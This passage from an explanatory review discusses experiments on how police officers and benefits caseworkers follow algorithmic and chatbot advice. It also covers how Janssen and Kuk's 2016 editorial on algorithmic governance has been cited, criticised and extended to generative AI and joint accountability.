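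Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers were prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. This can protect the public when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but not when both are biased in the same way, which can easily happen if the system learned from records that officers created. A well-designed system may also fail to correct a biased officer, however clear its explanations are.

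The experiment measured whether officers trusted and followed the advice. It doesn't show how many mistakes they catch, because neither location was the correct answer. The published article leaves out a group that received no advice. That group's choices appear in an earlier version, Selten's (2021) master's thesis *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors*. In the stabbing scenario, only 8 percent of officers without advice chose the less obvious location, and significantly more did so when the system recommended it without giving a reason. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but the effect was not significant across the three scenarios together. In the burglary scenario, officers without advice chose the two locations equally often, so there was hardly any shared judgement for the system to contradict.

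Other evidence from the public sector suggests that people don't simply obey computers. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments that compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily, including among 1,345 civil servants. Those civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Participants may also have trusted both the algorithm and the human expert too much, which comparing the two would not reveal.

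### When the advice is wrong and the subject is difficult

Caseworkers in Los Angeles were much easier to mislead than the Dutch police. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food assistance. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average and worked for nonprofits that help people apply. Some answered alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 percent.

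The chatbot's suggestions helped overall, raising caseworkers' accuracy from 49 to 70 percent. To measure the damage from bad advice, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which some people had received a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38 percent of these correctly without any suggestion, but only about 19 percent with a wrong one. Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 to 30 percent, so many of the caseworkers who missed these would probably have answered correctly without a suggestion.

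Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Their years of experience were only weakly related to how well they did, which is another reason to be cautious about the immigration experiment's finding on experience.

Confidence may explain the difference between the police and the caseworkers. Officers had training and firm intuitions about escape routes, while only 4 percent of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the questions. An agency is most likely to buy software for decisions its staff find hard, which are also the ones where they are least able to check it. Gosciak and colleagues did not test explanations, but they suggest quoting the policy so that a caseworker can check the chatbot's answer. The quotation would not explain how the chatbot reached its answer, and it would help only if caseworkers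 had time to read the policy.

### Checks that don't depend on one official

Matschak and colleagues recommend making people record their own judgement before they see the system's explanation. An agency could then at least see how often its officials change their minds, and in which direction. But this practice may not prevent many mistakes, since participants in their experiment also made a judgement first and still switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

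*Will Algorithms Blind People?* recommends involving more than one person in a decision. The results give this some support, because there was no case that most participants got wrong. People made different mistakes, so a second reader would often have disagreed with the first one's error. An agency would probably gain most if the second reader decided without seeing the algorithm's suggestion, since two people who see the same bad advice may both follow it.

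## How has the editorial been cited, criticised and developed?

Researchers have cited the editorial more than two hundred times, some for its argument that algorithms are political and others for little more than the growth of big data. A student reviewer called it shallow. Other authors have added a theory of legitimacy and evidence from cases. Janssen later applied the editorial's point about constant change to generative AI.

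### The citation count

Delft's research portal listed 226 citations for Janssen and Kuk's editorial in both May 2024 and April 2026, a figure from the research database SciVal. The figure is probably out of date, because Janssen (2025) cited the editorial again between those dates, in *Responsible governance of generative AI*.

The editorial's citation count is high even for Janssen. His biography on the website of ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance, lists over 600 refereed publications and more than 27,000 citations, an average of about 45 each. The comparison is rough because the biography is undated and its figures seem to come from Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of document than SciVal. But Google Scholar would probably give the editorial a higher total too.

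The citation count shows that people noticed the editorial, but not whether they agreed with it or which of its claims they used. Some of those who cited it had professional ties to Janssen. Simon Vydra, for example, was a doctoral researcher at Janssen's faculty when he cited it in an article for the journal that Janssen co-edits.

A citation of "Janssen and Kuk (2016)" may refer to the editorial or to *Big and open linked data (BOLD) in research, policy, and practice*, which the two published in another journal the same year. Only the citing work's reference list shows which one is meant.

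### What citing authors took from it

Vydra and Klievink (2019), in *Techno-optimism and policy-pessimism in the public sector big data debate*, cite the BOLD paper for the point that data mean nothing until somebody interprets them. They cite the editorial for the claim that algorithms seem neutral but belong to inherently political bureaucratic structures. They also cite it for the claim that complex algorithms can hide political choices, such as which data to include and how to combine them, and so make those choices hard for others to question.

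In their abstract, Janssen and Kuk express this worry on behalf of the public. Vydra and Klievink extend it to politicians, who have to base policy on results they can't question either. The more data a government has, the more of these choices its analysts make. Vydra and Klievink expect that policymakers with enough sources and methods to choose from will be able to call almost any policy "evidence-based".

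Vydra and Klievink describe two extreme positions on big data in government. Techno-optimists expect more data to produce better and faster decisions, while policy-pessimists look at how officials and politicians actually decide and expect little to change. Vydra and Klievink list both of Janssen and Kuk's papers among works that focus on political decision-making, but they don't treat either paper as outright pessimistic. They constructed the extremes themselves and think existing works lie between them.

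They advise asking whether a particular source suits a particular question, rather than arguing about big data in general. An accurate storm forecast is nearly all a government needs to plan an evacuation, since people who have left can't be hurt. An accurate forecast of poverty is much less useful, because it doesn't show what would reduce poverty. This qualifies Janssen and Kuk's criticism of technocratic governance, since some public problems do come close to being well defined, although somebody still has to decide how many false alarms residents should put up with.

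Privacy is a harder case for the technocrat. One way to protect people in a dataset is *k*-anonymity, which means removing or blurring details until each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Vydra and Klievink cite research in which this significantly distorted analysts' conclusions, even with *k* set at only 5. Better techniques can improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy but can't remove it. An agency therefore has to decide how much accuracy it will give up before it builds the system, rather than leave privacy for the engineers to fix later.

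Other authors use the editorial more as general background. Van Veenstra, Grommé and Djafari (2020), in *The use of public sector data analytics in the Netherlands*, cite it for the growing availability of data, the efficiency gains governments hope for, and the patchy evidence on actual use. They also cite it for bias as a major challenge, and only this citation draws on its criticism of algorithms. Their reference list includes the editorial but not the BOLD paper, which seems the more natural source for a statement about open data.

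Van Veenstra and colleagues' findings are more relevant to the editorial than the point they cited it for. In a web search between November 2018 and March 2019, they identified 74 uses of data analytics in the Dutch public sector. Rotterdam, for example, had put sensors in its waste containers. Twenty of the uses were for inspection and enforcement and 17 for criminal investigation. Only three were for forecasting economic trends, and all three were experiments.

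This fits Janssen and Kuk's description of algorithms performing mundane but important tasks. However, agencies don't put every system online, and van Veenstra and colleagues couldn't tell how representative their list was. They often couldn't identify the technology, so the list doesn't show how many agencies used the kind of continually changing algorithm that worried Janssen and Kuk.

### When an accurate algorithm is still a problem

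In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher explains why people might have good reason to object to an algorithm that nobody can understand, even if its decisions are always right and unbiased. If a tax authority used such an algorithm to choose whom to audit, most of the dangers in Janssen and Kuk's abstract would be absent.

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within it. Officials may still make the final decisions. He distinguishes two worries about such systems. Hiddenness is the covert collection and use of people's data, which threatens their privacy. Opacity, in his narrower sense, means that human reason can't follow how the system works. If SyRI was a simple decision tree, as the Dutch state maintained, the state could have made it understandable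 by publishing it. Publishing a system that is too complex for anyone to follow wouldn't make it understandable.

Danaher thinks opacity is at least as serious as hiddenness because it threatens legitimacy, the property a public process needs to have rightful authority over people. Some philosophers judge legitimacy only by results, while others judge it by the process, for instance by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher considers both, because either test alone leads to odd conclusions. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate evidence, and someone who cared only about the process might accept a clearly harmful decision because everyone had been treated with respect.

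Danaher's argument follows one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If some outcomes are better than others, and some people know better how to reach them, it seems decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. If algorithms are better than people at finding good outcomes, a government that cares about results has a reason to defer to them. That reason grows stronger as the algorithms improve, and citizens may have less and less part in decisions they can't understand.

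Having an official approve each result doesn't remove this threat, since she may be unable to question the results of a system she can't understand. Participants in the 2020 immigration experiment missed some mistakes even when they could look up the rules.

Danaher is also gloomier than Janssen and Kuk. He concludes that people probably can't resist algocracy or accommodate themselves to it without risking other things they value about public decisions. Involving users in design, as Janssen and Kuk propose, would let people take part, but it wouldn't make an incomprehensible system understandable. How much this matters depends on how much people must understand a system for its decisions to be legitimate. Legitimacy can't require everyone to understand everything, because jurors already rely on DNA evidence they couldn't check themselves.

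### Analysts and politicians with aims of their own

Danaher's argument is philosophical, whereas *Rationality and politics of algorithms* by van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues (2019) examines how data analysts and decision-makers dealt with each other in two cases of big data use. On a rational view of government, the analysts supply information and the decision-makers act on it. Van der Voort and colleagues found instead that both groups could act independently, and that big data gave them ample opportunity to do their jobs better but also to pursue their own interests.

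Janssen and Kuk had written that algorithms can favour a political orientation. The two cases shift attention to the people who run the algorithm and those who use its results, who may want different things from the same data. Vydra and Klievink, drawing on this study, describe analysts who reuse existing data and bring a politician a solution to a problem she didn't know about, so that she has to react to their agenda. An agency that wants to know why its data led to a certain policy may therefore have to ask who proposed the analysis, as well as who cleaned the data and set the thresholds. Two cases can show that such things happen, but not how common they are.

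### Is the editorial shallow?

The bluntest criticism comes from Elizabeth Moyer's annotation on UBC Wiki. She criticises the study's "relative shallowness" and says its information is "not new or novel", since other authors were already calling for a change of culture in how people use algorithms. She still sees some value in the editorial as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society by itself. The annotation is student coursework rather than a specialist's review, and Moyer doesn't name the earlier works she means.

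She has a point about novelty, because Introna and Danaher published similar worries at about the same time. But the discussion was still new. Danaher wrote that hiddenness already had a rich literature, while opacity had been debated less, although that was starting to change.

The charge of shallowness is partly unfair, because an editorial is meant to start a discussion and propose research, and its seven pages don't need to contain a study. But this also limits what the editorial can be used to prove. Anyone who cites it for the claim that algorithms reinforce past discrimination still needs evidence from another source, because the editorial offers only an argument.

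### Generative AI as a complex adaptive system

In his 2025 paper, Janssen places the editorial's point about constant change within the theory of complex adaptive systems. In such a system, many agents each respond to what is near them, and together they produce behaviour that none of them planned. A flock of birds, the usual example, moves as one without a leader because each bird follows a few simple rules. Janssen treats generative AI, which produces text, images or software code, as part of a complex adaptive system.

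In Janssen's version, the agents include people, algorithms, data and information systems. For example, a policy officer might ask a chatbot to draft a document and get one with a plausible mistake. If a colleague files it with documents that people wrote, and another system later uses the whole collection as its source, the mistake would look like established policy, even though everyone acted sensibly given what they could see. Janssen therefore wants organisations to keep track of which data are original. He also warns of model collapse, in which models that learn from generated material get worse.

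Janssen concludes that organisations can guide a system like this but can't fully control it. They should first simplify it if they can, then adopt a few basic principles, such as assessing a system's effect on society before releasing it. They may not have long to do so. Janssen cites a 2023 survey in which 75 percent of companies were considering a ban on generative AI, and one a year later in which 97 percent of organisations let their employees use it.

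The theory gives managers a good reason to look beyond the software. But it treats so many things as agents that it is hard to see what evidence would count against it, and Janssen doesn't test it on a case. The comparison between an organisation and a flock is also imperfect because birds, unlike people, have no reason to blame one another when something goes wrong.

### Joint accountability

In 2016 Janssen and Kuk called it difficult to hold algorithms accountable. Janssen now goes further, writing that developers and users of machines that learn on their own "cannot be held accountable" for the system's behaviour, because they lack control and influence over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can answer for it because its behaviour is predictable. Janssen takes this argument from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who called the problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He adds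 that managers may avoid responsibility for a system they don't understand, because it could harm their careers.

This seems too strong. A manager who can't predict a chatbot's next answer can still know that it makes mistakes, and she can answer for her decision to let it advise benefit claimants. Janssen seems to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where he compares giving staff generative AI to handing car keys to someone who can't drive. He expects the organisation to make sure that its staff know how to use the technology.

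Janssen proposes joint accountability. The organisation that uses the system, the developer and the software company would accept that they are accountable to one another for making it work properly, and would share responsibility for the consequences. They would assess risks together and tell one another what goes wrong. He expects that they might sometimes decide not to use a system at all.

An obvious objection to joint accountability is that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves nobody responsible. For example, a city's chatbot might wrongly tell a woman that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, so she never applies. The city might blame an update by the supplier, while the supplier blames the city's outdated documents. Under joint accountability they owe each other an explanation, but it is less clear which of them owes her one.

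Janssen recognises part of this problem. He writes that joint accountability risks a lack of "countervailing powers", meaning people with the position and motive to object. He proposes that an organisation make a named person responsible for each public value, such as privacy or equal treatment, and expect these people to disagree and sometimes say no to AI. He also wants several lines of defence, including auditors who can examine the algorithm.

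Naming a person responsible for each concern would make it harder for an organisation to ignore a danger before it launches a system. If nobody had checked whether the chatbot worked for people with poor Dutch, the city would know whom to ask. But the person responsible for equal treatment would answer only for that concern, not for the woman's lost benefit. Janssen lists complaint procedures, contracts and liability among many possible measures, but he doesn't explain how the partners should divide the cost of a mistake or which of them a citizen should turn to.

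In the law of damages, joint and several liability already lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of those responsible, who then settle the shares among themselves. The woman could claim from the city, and the city could pursue its supplier. This would fit Janssen's idea that the partners should be accountable to one another, though he doesn't propose it.

He does want organisations to assign clear accountabilities before they use AI in real life, and to test those arrangements in a sandbox, a trial environment where mistakes do no harm. A city could include a wrongly refused claimant in the trial to see whether anyone takes her case.
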